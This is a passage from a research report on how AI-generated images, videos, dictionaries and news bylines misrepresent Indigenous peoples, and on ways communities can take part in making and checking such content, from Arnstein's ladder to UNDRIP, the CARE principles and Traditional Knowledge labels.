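The researchers planned to build a general-purpose tool but dropped the idea after the workshops, concluding that cultural knowledge depends too much on local relationships for one tool to fit every community. They also propose keeping the reports and sources on local servers. Immersion teachers said they already hesitate to put their own lessons online, where hostile people might mock or misuse them, so the material most useful for checking a chatbot may never reach a public website. The workshops disagreed about who should look after the material. One favoured state education officials, such as the Office of Hawaiian Education, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred that each school keep its own.

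## Who is harmed when generated cultural content is published without the community?

A teacher on Oʻahu who doubts a generated worksheet can throw it away before the class sees it. Once somebody sells the same material as a paperback or posts it on a video channel, it reaches people who may have nobody to ask about it, and the publisher usually can't send them a correction. The best-documented cases come from Australia, New Zealand and Canada, probably because Indigenous newsrooms there watch for them.

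Most of the evidence is testimony from community members about what the content did to them or what they fear it will do to others. Testimony is good evidence of offence and distress but weak evidence of harms such as lost income. In a few cases, an expert has also documented errors in the content that anyone can check. Experiments that measure effects on viewers are rarer, and hardly any include members of the communities depicted.

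### Members who see themselves misrepresented

Adobe Stock is a marketplace where contributors upload pictures and customers license them. In March 2025 the National Indigenous Times, an Australian news outlet, searched it for AI-generated pictures of "Indigenous Australians". Guenzler (2025), in *Adobe slammed for use of AI-Generated images of Indigenous people and artworks*, reported that many of the people pictured did not look Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. Some children looked South-East Asian, and one man wore a headband in a Native American style. Several image descriptions used the word "Aborigine", which is outdated and offensive.

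Many of the figures also had random markings on their faces and bodies. In *The problem with AI generated images*, written for the Arts Law Centre of Australia, Okely explains that real markings belong to a particular language group, can hold sacred knowledge, and follow strict rules for design and use. So there is no general Aboriginal pattern that a made-up one could be simplifying. McMullan and Stasiuk (2025), in *How AI images are flattening Indigenous cultures*, describe the harm as flattening, a form of cultural erasure.

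Hannah McGlade, a Noongar woman and a senior Indigenous fellow at the UN's human rights office, called the pictures disrespectful to peoples who have suffered colonisation and violence. She said Adobe had to respect the UN's principles on business and human rights, and suggested a boycott if it did nothing. Adobe said it was "on a journey of reconciliation" and continually audited its collections. It also said pictures on the site reflect their contributors' creative vision and "should not be interpreted as factual" unless marked as editorial. It did not address many of the newspaper's questions about training data and consultation.

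Adobe's defence is weak for a picture titled "Indigenous kids", because a customer who wants a picture of Indigenous children for a health leaflet will find it and have no reason to think it shows nobody in particular. The defence might work for a picture titled "Figure in ochre". The newspaper documented the errors with screenshots but did not count how many of the site's pictures had them.

Reporters could find and question the maker of "Bush Legend", Keagan Mason, who lives in Hawke's Bay, New Zealand. In December 2025 he began posting videos in which an AI-generated Aboriginal man called Jarren stands on red earth and talks about snakes, crocodiles and night parrots. Jarren often wears body paint, and a didgeridoo plays in the background. Te Ao Māori News' *Man behind ‘digital blackface’ controversy revealed as living in NZ* (2026) reported about 206,000 followers across three platforms,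 most of whom seemed to think Jarren was real. Subscribers paid $3.49 a month. Mason's previous project used AI-generated Māori presenters to deliver made-up news.

Tamika Worrell, who teaches critical Indigenous studies at Macquarie University in Sydney, called the character "AI generated blackface" that claims cultural authority for profit. Peter Lucas-Jones, who runs the Māori media company Te Hiku Media, said it was not Mason's story to tell, whatever his intentions. In NITV's *No Mob, No Country* (2026), Corey Tutt, a Kamilaroi man who founded Deadly Science, raised a wider worry about AI images that resemble people who have died. Many Aboriginal communities restrict the showing of images of their dead. Damian Duffy, a non-Indigenous nature guide, objected that the videos might encourage people to approach venomous animals.

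Mason defended the series, saying it was about wildlife and conservation. He said he had never presented it as Indigenous storytelling or as speaking for any group, and had always clearly labelled it as digitally created. He also disputed reports that he was South African, saying he was a New Zealander who had lived there for over 30 years. In response to critics, he had Jarren tell viewers who disliked the channel to "scroll and move on".

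His claim about labelling is only partly right. The page descriptions called the content "digitally created", and NITV found a mention of AI-generated visuals. But Guenzler (2026), in *Social media accounts featuring AI-generated Indigenous host slammed as 'digital Blackface'*, found no AI label on the videos on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both platforms, says it may require a label for realistic video. The pages also used filters that deleted comments calling the videos AI-generated. People scrolling through videos rarely read page descriptions, so the filters removed the correction they were most likely to see.

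The claim that Jarren represents no culture is harder to accept. If the channel is only about animals, the paint and the didgeridoo add nothing except the impression that the presenter has inherited his knowledge of the land. Edward Curtis chose objects for much the same effect. The wildlife content also had errors. Guenzler pointed out a skeleton of a thylacine, the extinct Tasmanian tiger, wrongly shown with bones in its ear-flaps.

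Worrell also describes a less obvious harm in Live Science's *Indigenous TikTok star 'Bush Legend' is actually AI-generated*. She reports reading comments that praised Jarren while denigrating all other Indigenous people. These comments harm the Indigenous people who read them, not Mason. This is one reader's testimony, though somebody could count the comments that are still online.

Sometimes generated content misrepresents a specific person. Donita Large, a Cree singer-songwriter from Saddle Lake First Nation in Alberta, released an album called *The Ancestors* in early 2026. On 10 February a news site illustrated its article about the album with a generated picture of a different woman, who had darker skin and beaded earrings. Behind her stood a ghostly second figure in a beaded headpiece, and Large's name appeared on the picture. In Native News Online's *Indigenous artist Donita Large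 speaks out after AI-generated image replaces her likeness* (2026), Large called the picture a visual stereotype of what Indigenous people "should" look like and said it had caused her distress. This account reports that the site had published no correction, but it doesn't name the site and gives only Large's side. The error is still clear from photographs of Large.

### Experiments on viewers

Much of the psychological research on how stereotyped images affect the people they depict concerns Native American sports mascots. *Oh, the places you'll go* (Fryberg and Eason, 2024) summarises the results. In experiments published in 2008 by the psychologist Stephanie Fryberg and colleagues, seeing mascots lowered Native participants' self-esteem, their sense of their community's worth and their academic aspirations. Other researchers found more stress, depression, anxiety and anger among people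 who had seen such images, whether controversial or not.

*Game over*, a 2026 article on health harms in sport, describes an experiment using Chief Wahoo, the grinning red-faced logo that Cleveland's baseball team wore until 2018. Some Indigenous high school students who had briefly seen the logo reported lower community worth than a control group and described fewer academic futures for themselves. Other Indigenous students became more hostile and depressed after seeing supposedly neutral Sioux imagery. These findings matter for generated content because much of it is flattering, and the research gives little reason to assume that a flattering stereotype, such as a dignified elder in a sepia portrait, is harmless.

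But mascots differ from generated pictures in ways that could matter. A school or team chooses a mascot and displays it for years, and a Native pupil may have to watch classmates cheer for it. A badly painted figure on a stock-photo site may just make the same pupil laugh. The mascot experiments also measured short-term effects. The review *Racism and Indigenous Adolescent Development* found studies in which perceived discrimination was not associated with self-esteem among Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adolescents, and another that found few long-term effects among Native American adolescents. Those studies asked about discrimination in general and showed no images, so they don't contradict the mascot experiments, but they suggest that a drop in self-esteem in the laboratory may not last.

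The best experiment with AI-generated images of a non-Western group tested outsiders. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) recruited English-speaking Americans online and registered their plan in advance. In one of four studies, participants estimated what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards after seeing six generated pictures of Middle Eastern men. Some saw pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, all of bearded men, and others saw pictures from a version that the researchers had adjusted to vary the faces. A control group saw no pictures. A matching study asked about women and headcovers.

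In both studies the uniform pictures raised people's estimates above the control group's, and the varied ones lowered them. So a handful of generated pictures can change what outsiders believe about a people, at least for a few minutes. The researchers treat a higher estimate as a sign of bias, but it is less accurate only if the true share is lower. An estimate about beards is also weak evidence of how someone treats a Middle Eastern neighbour.

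AlDahoul and colleagues also told some participants that AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had. They found no significant difference and concluded that only the content mattered. But both groups knew that they were not looking at photographs, so the experiment can't show what happens when someone who believes Jarren is real learns that he isn't. It therefore can't show that the labels Mason cites in his defence would not have helped.

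In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), people from stereotyped groups reported more distress and lower collective self-esteem after exposure to AI-written stereotypes. *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (2024) had called for this kind of research on text. *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed* (2024) offers a good design for studying pictures, which separates changes in what viewers believe from the harm they feel, though it concerns gender. No experiment appears to have shown members of a particular people generated pictures of that people and compared their reactions with their reactions to an accurate photograph.

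Such an experiment would need a careful baseline because viewers already hold stereotypes. Fryberg and Eason report that more than 40% of non-Native Americans openly agree that Native people are "people of the past", and few of them can have got that idea from an image generator.

### Artists, models and reporters

Kylie Hill, a Wanyi and Kalkadoon artist, objected to Adobe's pictures because some of them imitated Aboriginal art. "It's taking money away from real artists," she told the National Indigenous Times. Two sisters on Canada's Pacific coast raised the same concern in Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Nuu-chah-nulth artists speak out against AI-generated art and fashion models* (June 2026). Koyah Morgan-Banke, of the Toquaht and Secwépemc First Nations, is a model who also draws formline, a style of several coastal peoples in which a continuous line connects the whole design. Her sister Bayja, who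 taught her, is a full-time illustrator for a firm that serves Indigenous businesses.

Koyah said she competes with computer-generated models for jobs. Some contracts also ask a model to let the client make an AI version of her for a flat fee. While working in Colombia, Koyah, who doesn't speak Spanish well, feared signing a form and turning up in a diaper advertisement two years later. Dozens of free generators now produce formline in seconds without paying the artists whose style they copy. Koyah called the results "formline vomit". She isn't against AI in general, and as a neuroscience student she finds it exciting for analysing data.

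Bayja objected partly because generating an image skips the drawing, which she treats as a form of storytelling and a refuge in hard times. She also said that AI takes jobs from an already small pool, and she wanted the law to require people to disclose its use. No company answered the sisters, since they had not accused any particular one. In its national AI strategy, launched the same month, the Canadian government promised work on transparency, including watermarks for generated content.

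Koyah's account of the contracts is first-hand and would be easy to confirm. The loss of work is much less certain, because neither sister named a job that had gone to a machine. It is also uncertain in the Bush Legend case. Reconciliation SA's *Beyond appropriation* argues that such channels occupy space that could support real Aboriginal people, and Terri Janke, a Wuthathi, Yadhaigana and Meriam lawyer, told NITV she would rather see real Indigenous rangers. Such displacement is plausible, since viewers have limited time, but some of Jarren's 206,000 followers might never have looked for a real ranger. The controversy may also have helped real rangers, because critics urged people to follow them and community pages instead. The platforms could settle this with their data on what former followers watched next.

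Copying is sometimes easier to trace. The Coconet TV's *The Cost of “Just Playing with AI”* reports that someone used AI to remake artwork by the Chamoru-Micronesian artist Gillian Dueñas without her permission. It also describes how AI lightens dark Pacific faces. A repost of such work went viral before it came down. Dueñas can put her original beside the copy, which is usually impossible for an illustrator who suspects that a generator learned from her designs.

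We-News, a website owned by a company in Hong Kong, runs 121 AI "correspondents". One of them, "Leah Qammaniq", was presented as an Inuk journalist who grew up in the North, with a generated portrait and a writing style that the site called "warm, precise, and deeply local". Nunatsiaq News' *‘The theft is blatant’* (2026) showed that her stories came from the work of the newspaper's own reporters, CBC North and Nunavut News. Canadian HR Reporter's *‘AI correspondents’* (2026) identifies two more invented Indigenous reporters on the site, one supposedly from a Yukon First Nation and one of Dene heritage.

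Since the reporting was real, the site's articles may have been mostly accurate, but the person was fake. The harm fell on the newsrooms. Nunatsiaq News's managing editor, Corey Larocque, said the site could "conceivably take away advertising dollars", though nobody has measured the loss. Paul Deegan, who heads a publishers' association, said most newspapers can't afford to sue across borders.

The site labels its correspondents as AI and claims that multiple sources confirm every story, but email from reporters to its contact address bounced. By October it seemed to have disappeared from Google's search results, according to The Canadian Press' *Byline or bot?* (2026). Google's apparent removal of the site probably did more than any complaint to the publisher could have.

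The fakes also make people trust real artists less. The magazine Up Here reports that people assumed the northern Indigenous animator Koyczan had used AI, partly because of the Adobe affair. Koyczan and other digital artists have had to post time-lapse footage of themselves at work to prove they had not. This takes hours that a painter with a canvas to show does not have to spend, and digital artists would face the same suspicion even if every buyer preferred human work.

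### Learners of a language

In autumn 2024, customers noticed a series of books on Amazon with nearly identical covers, each listing the most common words of a language such as Plains Cree, Ojibwe, Inuktitut or Yurok. The books cost 45 to 65 Canadian dollars. The Cree volumes were credited to "Thomas Bear", described as a distinguished language expert. In *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book*, APTN News reported that it found no trace of Bear outside Amazon. It asked Kevin Lewis, a Plains Cree instructor from Ministikwan Lake Cree Nation, to look at sample pages. Lewis had never heard of Bear, though teachers in the field mostly know one another. Most of the words were mistranslated or invented. Lewis also doubted the point of a whole volume of Cree adjectives, since Cree builds its sentences around verbs and has hardly any adjectives.

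Antti Arppe, a linguist at the University of Alberta, checked the opening entries of the Plains Cree word lists one by one. Arppe found that five of the first eight verbs and three of the first seven nouns were entirely wrong (*AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence*, technical report, 2024).

| Cree word | Meaning in the book | Actual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *amisk* | time | beaver |
| *êkwa* | thing | and |
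| *mîcisow* | get | he or she has a meal |
| *itêw* | be | he or she speaks to someone |
| *niteh* | want | my heart |
| *nâpêw* | man | man |

The correct entry in the last row is part of the problem, because a beginner who already knows *nâpêw* will take it as a sign that the book is reliable and can't tell which of the other words are wrong. The example sentences were no better. The English one for "life" repeated the idea of embracing it three times.

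A Cree teacher and a linguist found the errors independently, so they are as well documented as anything in these cases. A machine probably wrote the books, but this has not been proved. Three detection programs rated the introduction to Bear's book as entirely AI-generated, but such programs make mistakes. Arppe also asked ChatGPT for common Cree words and got similar nonsense. It correctly translated *mīcisow* as "to eat" in a list of verbs, but translated it as "good" in a list of adjectives. Current models may well do better, but the books people already own will still contain the errors.

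Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic, the Anishinaabemowin (Ojibwe language) coordinator of the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario, bought the Ojibwe verb book and found it "riddled with inaccurate translations". In Becking's *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*, she says that learners who trust it will have to unlearn what they studied, and may give up, hurt and discouraged. Canada's residential schools punished children for speaking these languages, so many adults who now want to learn one have no fluent parent to correct them. In her view, such books also threaten the languages' survival.

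McLeod-Shabogesic had spotted the errors herself, so she was describing what she feared for others. Neither report quotes a learner whom the books had misled. Bear's book had three reviews on Amazon, all calling it a scam, so some buyers noticed. But buyers who believed in it would have had no reason to complain. Researchers could find out whether such books mislead beginners by giving them a page from one and testing them a month later, although it would be unkind to do that to people trying to recover their grandparents' language.

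Amazon told APTN News that it removes books that break its guidelines and suspends their publishers' accounts. It took down the Cree adjectives book and several others after the reporters contacted it. A handful of similar books stayed on sale, and the Ojibwe series, which had disappeared after an outcry on social media, came back under new listings. Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated text, but someone who invents an expert is unlikely to do so.

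### Archives and later models

False content can also mislead later generations. In August 2025, several Facebook history pages shared a picture of a tall, thin figure about six metres high on a sandstone cliff in Western Australia, supposedly a Wandjina, a creation spirit. *AI-generated Aboriginal art fakes 'disrespectful and upsetting'* (Dirga, 2025), an Australian Associated Press fact check, reports that the picture appears to be AI-generated and that experts said it did not match the region's traditional art. The correction is on the agency's website, but saved or reposted copies of the picture won't include it.

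A researcher who comes across such a picture in twenty years will have less information than Dirga had. We-News illustrated the Kivalliq Games, a regional sports event in Nunavut, with a generated scene. Nunatsiaq News could point out the errors at once because it knew that only one event, the walrus pull, had taken place outdoors. If Nunatsiaq News's photographs disappear and the generated image survives with an Inuk byline, the image will look like the community's own record.

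Developers gather training material from the same web pages, so the errors could also return in new models. The stock-site pictures are particularly likely to be included, because the CLIP filter favours stock sites and neat English captions such as "Indigenous kids". Adobe has said it trains its image generator, Firefly, on licensed material that includes Adobe Stock. None of this shows that the pictures Guenzler found were used to train a model, and developers can filter out AI-generated pictures they recognise.

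The danger is greatest for languages with little text online. A single fake dictionary could make up a noticeable share of the Cree on the web, but would be a tiny addition to the billions of pages in English. Arppe had asked ChatGPT for ten verbs, and feared that someone could ask for a thousand, in any language. Nobody has measured how much of the Cree in current AI training data comes from books like Thomas Bear's, and outsiders can't easily find out.

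## How can community members take part in making and checking the content?

Kevin Lewis, a Plains Cree instructor, saw pages from Thomas Bear's book only because reporters showed them to him. The book was already on sale, so he could warn buyers but had no say in whether it was published. Before printing, the publisher could have notified him, asked for his comments, hired him as a co-author or let his community decide whether the book should be published. People call all of these "community participation", and the main difference between them is who makes the decision.

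### Arnstein's ladder

Writers on AI still measure participation with a scale from American urban renewal. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight ways officials involved poor residents in federal programmes, from those that gave residents the least power to those that gave them the most.

1. Manipulation: officials put residents on advisory committees to win their support.
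2. Therapy: officials treat the residents' powerlessness as a fault in the residents and try to cure it.
3. Informing: officials tell residents about plans, usually too late for them to change anything.
4. Consultation: officials invite opinions and may ignore them.
5. Placation: a few residents sit on a board and advise, but officials keep the right to decide.
6. Partnership: residents negotiate with officials, and the two sides make trade-offs.
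7. Delegated power: residents hold most of the votes.
8. Citizen control: residents run the programme.

Arnstein did not count manipulation or therapy as participation. She called informing, consultation and placation "tokenism" because residents could speak but had no assurance that officials would act on what they heard. Four degrees of involvement are enough for most decisions about generated content: makers may tell community members what they are doing, consult them (which includes placation), work with them as partners, or leave them in control.

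Consultation can mislead when people don't know their options, as one of Arnstein's examples shows. Repeated surveys found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the mothers had answered without knowing what else was on offer. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. A publisher who shows members four generated pictures of a festival and asks which is the most accurate runs the same risk, because members have no way to say they would prefer a photograph, a local illustrator or no picture.

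Consultation can still change a plan. Planners in Denver assumed that residents needed shopping lessons because local storekeepers overcharged them. The residents pointed out that these storekeepers also gave them credit and cashed their cheques, so the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder is a simplification. She thought real programmes might need 150 rungs, and she warned that neither the residents nor the officials were a single bloc. Because the ladder measures only power, it also leaves out that members with full control can still make a poor picture and that an adviser with no vote can prevent one.

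AI developers seldom go beyond informing or consulting people, according to *The Right to AI* (2025). *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar conclusion from 80 research papers on self-described "participatory AI" and interviews with 12 of the papers' authors. Most projects asked people about particular settings but did not let them make the main design decisions. The researchers often wanted to do more but lacked the time or money. Some used human or algorithmic stand-ins for participants. A chatbot posing as an Aboriginal reviewer would be one such stand-in, and might repeat the errors it was supposed to catch. The review is three years old, but it probably overstates participation in the field as a whole, because companies that consult nobody don't write papers about participation.

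Delgado and colleagues also distinguish between involving people because it may improve the result and involving them because those affected by a system have a right to take part. A publisher who cares only about accuracy may be content with a good adviser, but one who thinks community members have a right to decide has to offer at least partnership.

### Seven decisions about one schoolbook

Suppose a London publisher wants AI-generated pictures for a schoolbook about a Mende festival in Sierra Leone. The table shows what Mende villagers would do at each stage of the work.

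| Stage | Told | Consulted | Partners | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the subject | Hear that a book about the festival is coming | Comment on the publisher's list of scenes | Agree the scenes with the publisher, and can strike one out | Choose the scenes, or decide against a book |
| Supplying material | Hear which photographs the publisher used | Suggest or lend photographs | Agree which photographs to use and on what terms | Keep the collection and decide who may use it |
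| Prompting or training | Read how the publisher made the pictures | Suggest words for the prompts | Write prompts, or train a model, alongside the publisher's staff | Run the system, or hire someone to run it |
| Reviewing | See the finished book | Point out errors, which the publisher may leave in | Decide with the publisher what to correct | Set the standard and do the checking |
| Approving | Learn the publication date | Give an opinion | Sign alongside the publisher, who can't print without them | Give or refuse permission |
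| Sharing income | Learn what the book earned | Receive a fee for their time | Receive a share that a contract fixes | Receive the income and pay the publisher for its work |
| Withdrawing | Hear that the book has gone | Ask the publisher to withdraw it | Can require withdrawal on agreed grounds | Withdraw it themselves |

Community members can have more say at some stages than at others. For example, the publisher might leave the whole review to Mende teachers and still keep all the income. Anyone who claims that members "took part" therefore needs to say at which stages, and the early ones usually matter more. If the publisher has already settled on a chapter about masks, even excellent reviewers can only make that chapter more accurate. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that consultation is not enough while somebody else sets the agenda, holds the data and chooses the criteria for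 judging the result. For the schoolbook, those are decisions about the subject, the material and the review.

Community members can have a lot of influence over a review without drawing anything. They can help write the marking scheme, as in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026). They can also warn one another about faults, as Hawaiian teachers would with the browser extension that Zhao and colleagues designed. Reviewing a book doesn't include the power to approve it. If a reviewer finds nine mistakes, the publisher may correct only two, but someone with the power of approval can hold back the book until the publisher corrects all nine.

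Withdrawal is harder with AI than with print. A publisher can stop selling a book and pulp the remaining copies. If a developer has trained a model on the village's photographs, deleting the photographs doesn't delete what the model learned from them, and retraining a large model is expensive. Members who supply photographs for training should therefore agree with the developer beforehand on what withdrawal would mean.

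### Midjourney in five countries

AIAI ("Artificial Intelligence, Art and Indigeneity") began as an academic's idea and gave its Indigenous participants more say as it went on. Thea Pitman, a professor of Latin American studies at the University of Leeds, leads the project. In *Thea Pitman*, an interview for the research-computing network N8 CIR, she recalls that her colleague Tom Jackson had the idea and that they discussed it in the summer of 2022. Sebastián Gerlic, director of the Brazilian Indigenous arts organisation Thydêwá, and the Bolivian textile artist Sandra de Berduccy provided contacts and ran the online meetings.

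In 2023, 18 people from Indigenous communities in Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile and Peru, including artists, writers and community leaders, wrote prompts together for Midjourney versions 5 and 5.1 and discussed the pictures (Rauh, Pitman and De Berduccy, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Indigenous (Self-)Representation*). Other accounts of the project give 17 participants. Pitman's slides for an early talk, *'These Aren't My Relatives!'*, show the pictures they got from prompts naming peoples such as the Tikuna and the Kaingang. Some other prompts already contained stereotypes. One asked for "mud hut, survival, farming", so a picture of a mud hut would not be evidence that Midjourney added the stereotype.

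The team ran a better test at its first meeting, when it asked the tool for pictures of Indigenous peoples 50 years from now. Alex Potiguara, a researcher from Brazil's Potiguara people whom the team invited to join, describes the results in *Povos indígenas e a (co)criação artificial* ("Indigenous peoples and artificial (co-)creation") (Potiguara, 2024). The scenes were futuristic, but the people in them looked like those whom colonial chroniclers had described, and nobody had a mobile phone. Participants wondered whether phones would simply look different by then, or whether the tool reflected a belief that Indigenous people don't have them. An artist called Mariela noticed that the Indigenous children always looked serious while other children, usually white, were smiling.

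Mariela's observation includes a comparison with other people, which many larger studies lack, although nobody reports a count. The participants also asked whether a picture made with Midjourney could have a soul, a concern that a better model would not resolve. An artisan who makes a necklace for a particular person goes into the forest, chooses the seeds with that person in mind and, the makers believe, gives the necklace life.

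Rauh and colleagues report that the participants were disappointed with the pictures but enthusiastic about the control they had over how they represented themselves. They controlled only the prompts and the choice of pictures. Midjourney's developers had already chosen the training data, which the participants couldn't see or change. Some of their enthusiasm may have come from the pleasure of trying a new tool.

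The participants gained more say after that. In January 2024 some of them met for five days in Maringá, in southern Brazil, with Kaingang and Guarani people from the region, and drafted a seven-point manifesto for what they called good living in the digital world. They wanted codes of ethics for digital technology, with Indigenous representatives chosen by their own peoples. They also wanted training for Indigenous people at every stage of making technology, including phone design, and limits on the use of data they had not agreed to share. They objected to anyone imposing digital tools on people who don't want them.

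The team then built an image generator on Stable Diffusion that runs offline, so participants' material doesn't go to a company. They can train it on their own textile patterns, clothing and facial features. Many of the remaining problems are practical. Computers are designed for one user with one password, which is a poor fit for a community that looks after its patterns collectively. Some participants have slow connections and see the pictures on small, often broken phones. Stable Diffusion also retains what it learned from the web, so the custom training adds to a stock of outsiders' pictures rather than replacing it.

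Academics still held the money and most of the formal responsibility. University of Leeds' *AIAI* lists a budget of £56,000 for the main project, and University of Leeds' *INDIGENIA* lists £50,000 for the follow-up that led to the manifesto. Two of the non-Indigenous researchers planned a talk, *AIAI*, with the other members' permission and video recordings of some of the artists. The project's book, University of London Press' *Artificial Intelligence, Art and Indigeneity*, came out in September 2026. Its three editors come from the research team, but Indigenous artists and writers wrote the central chapters, which appear in Spanish or Portuguese as well as English. On Arnstein's ladder, the participants were well below partnership when the researchers chose the subject, but had reached it by the time they were training their own models.

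### Slogans on Persian carpets

Rida Qadri, who led the 2023 study of South Asian viewers, took a different approach to art from the Persian Gulf region, mostly Iran. In *Dialogue with the Machine and Dialogue with the Art World*, Qadri, Mirowski and colleagues (2024) paired three artists with three experts: an art historian, an architectural historian and a museum curator. They met in a workshop, the artists experimented for several weeks with whatever tools and data they liked, and the participants discussed the results in a second workshop.

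An Iranian artist tried to add slogans from Iran's recent protests, such as "Woman, Life, Freedom", to AI-generated pictures of historical carpets and ceramics. The idea came from the first workshop, where the curator had described how Western collectors imagined Persianness and the art historian had described Persianness as everyday resistance. The lettering blended beautifully into the weave, but it was gibberish. It reminded the curator of nineteenth-century European Orientalist painters, who filled in the writing on carpets with decorative squiggles.

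Another artist trained three models to create a female Iranian character: one on Instagram photographs, one on an online archive of women's lives under the Qajar dynasty, which ruled until 1925, and one on traditional Iranian paintings. Each source made up for something missing in the others. Instagram shows women today but favours certain looks, and the archive preserves women's view of the Qajar period. The artist proposed a shared library of AI training material that anyone could add to and correct, like Wikipedia.

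The art historian was uneasy about this kind of openness and said "maybe it's OK for Iran to have these secrets". The remaining artist agreed that open access isn't good in itself and suggested a library that only certain people could use. Either an open or a restricted library would give Iranians more control over the material, but any company could copy the material in an open one. A maker who consults only the first artist would conclude that the community wants its archives online.

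The artists decided what to make, which data to use and what method to follow, but researchers at Google chose the region, recruited everyone through personal contacts and ran the workshops. Some of the artists and experts co-authored the paper, which gave them a say in how it described the work. But the paper describes no obligation for any developer to act on what they said. All three experts worked at American universities or British museums, and a weaver in Isfahan might have raised other points about the carpets.

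### Training a small model in a workshop

The company Gooey.AI and the Goethe-Institut in India launched the Beyond Bias project in March 2025. *Beyond Bias* (Prasad, Singh and Simmons, 2026) reports nine workshops with over 200 participants and 24 organisations. Participants collected pictures, used them to adapt an image model called Flux, and compared the results with those of ordinary systems.

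They adapted the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a training method that needs little enough computing power to use in a workshop. An image model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers. LoRA leaves each grid *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin grids, *B* and *A*, so the model works with *W* + *B* × *A*. If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If *B* is 1,000 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 1,000, they contain 16,000 in total, and training changes only those. They are saved in a small separate file. A group that changes its mind can delete this file, which is much easier than removing a style from the large model, provided that nobody has copied it.

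When participants asked ordinary systems for Mughal miniatures, they mostly got a generic Indian royal court with symmetrical palaces and none of the crowded storytelling of real miniatures. With their own models, participants made miniatures of women riding bicycles and protesting in New Delhi. One participant worked from her own embroidery. Participants judged the pictures from their own models better, but Prasad and colleagues report no scores, and people tend to like what they have just made. Participants also complained that their small models were built on a commercial one whose training data they could not inspect.

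The tool's designers changed it in response to each workshop. They added support for Hindi prompts, which the tool translates into English, and a display of the water and electricity that each run uses. At a workshop at the Royal College of Art in London, participants could choose whether to share their datasets publicly for training future models. So participants controlled their own material and pictures and were consulted about the tool. However, institutions in the United States, Britain, the European Union and India wrote the project's guiding manifesto at two roundtables. One of the paper's authors works for Gooey.AI, which has an interest in showing that its tool gives people agency.

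Prasad and colleagues don't report how many participants belonged to the communities whose art they worked with. Participants also made variations on the Lascaux cave paintings, whose makers have no living community. A student from Pune may learn a lot by training a model on another community's embroidery, but the embroiderers haven't taken part in making or checking the content.

### Declarations, protocols and law

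None of these three projects was required to involve community members. Several international and national documents call for such participation. "Bush Legend", the AI-generated Aboriginal wildlife presenter, is a useful test of what they cover because he doesn't seem to copy any single person or artwork.

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. Four of its articles bear on generated content.

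- Article 11 covers the right to practise and revive cultural traditions, including designs, ceremonies, art and literature. States should provide redress for cultural and spiritual property that others took without free, prior and informed consent.
- Article 14 covers the right of Indigenous peoples to set up and control their own schools.
- Article 15 covers the right to have the dignity and diversity of their cultures appropriately reflected in education and public information.
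- Article 31 covers the right to maintain, control, protect and develop their cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and cultural expressions, and their intellectual property in them.

None of these rights depends on someone copying a particular work. Article 15 fits generated content best, since a picture can fail to reflect a people's dignity and diversity even if it takes nothing from them. It is less clear whether article 11 covers the presenter, because his made-up body paint imitates a kind of design that can be sacred but doesn't copy an actual one. Article 14 could let a community keep generated lessons out of its own schools, but not out of other schools.

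But the Declaration is a resolution, not a treaty, and its duties fall on states, so Keagan Mason, who made the presenter, has no duties under it. States can write it into their own law. In 2021 Canada passed an act that commits its federal government to bringing Canadian laws into line with the Declaration. Such an act would affect a publisher only if the government changed a law that applied to publishers.

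The CARE principles for data are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Sapignoli and Hudson (2026), in *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence*, trace them to a 2018 workshop in Botswana, and Maui Hudson helped to write them. They complement the older FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that FAIR leaves open who decides, so a collection can be open to all and still violate a community's authority. Governments and international bodies have brought CARE into policy frameworks, but it is not binding by itself. An archive that adopts it could refuse to supply photographs for training, but this would have little effect on Mason, who only had to type a request into a system that somebody else had already trained.

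Communities can use Traditional Knowledge labels to attach their wishes to cultural material. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) describes the labels as metadata (information attached to a file) that records a community's authority and permissions and travels with the data. The Passamaquoddy of Maine, for example, have put them on recordings that an anthropologist made of them in 1890, and the Library of Congress shows the labels in its catalogue. One label marks the recordings as not for sale. The labels are only requests, though, and software that gathers files from the web can ignore or remove them. A newly generated picture also doesn't carry the labels of the pictures that the model learned from.

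The Australian protocols on Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property have the broadest scope. The best-known set is True Tracks, ten principles from the lawyer Terri Janke that include consent, cultural integrity, secrecy, attribution and sharing benefits. In *Writing and Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property in an AI World*, Janke (2026) argues that a writer who uses AI should still ask whether the right people have consented and whether the story is accurate. Those questions apply to the presenter regardless of what he copies. The protocols bind only people who agree to them, for instance by taking a grant from Creative Australia, the national arts funding agency, which requires recipients to follow its own protocols. A video maker with no grant or contract can ignore them.

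Copyright binds everyone, but it protects only particular works. Janke explains that a person who records an elder's story owns the copyright in the text, and the elder has no rights over the knowledge unless the elder is the writer. Okely adds that a generated picture probably has no copyright in Australia if no human put independent intellectual effort into it, so any Indigenous designs in it would be unprotected. A community that made pictures with its own AI tool might therefore be unable to stop a souvenir company from printing them on towels.

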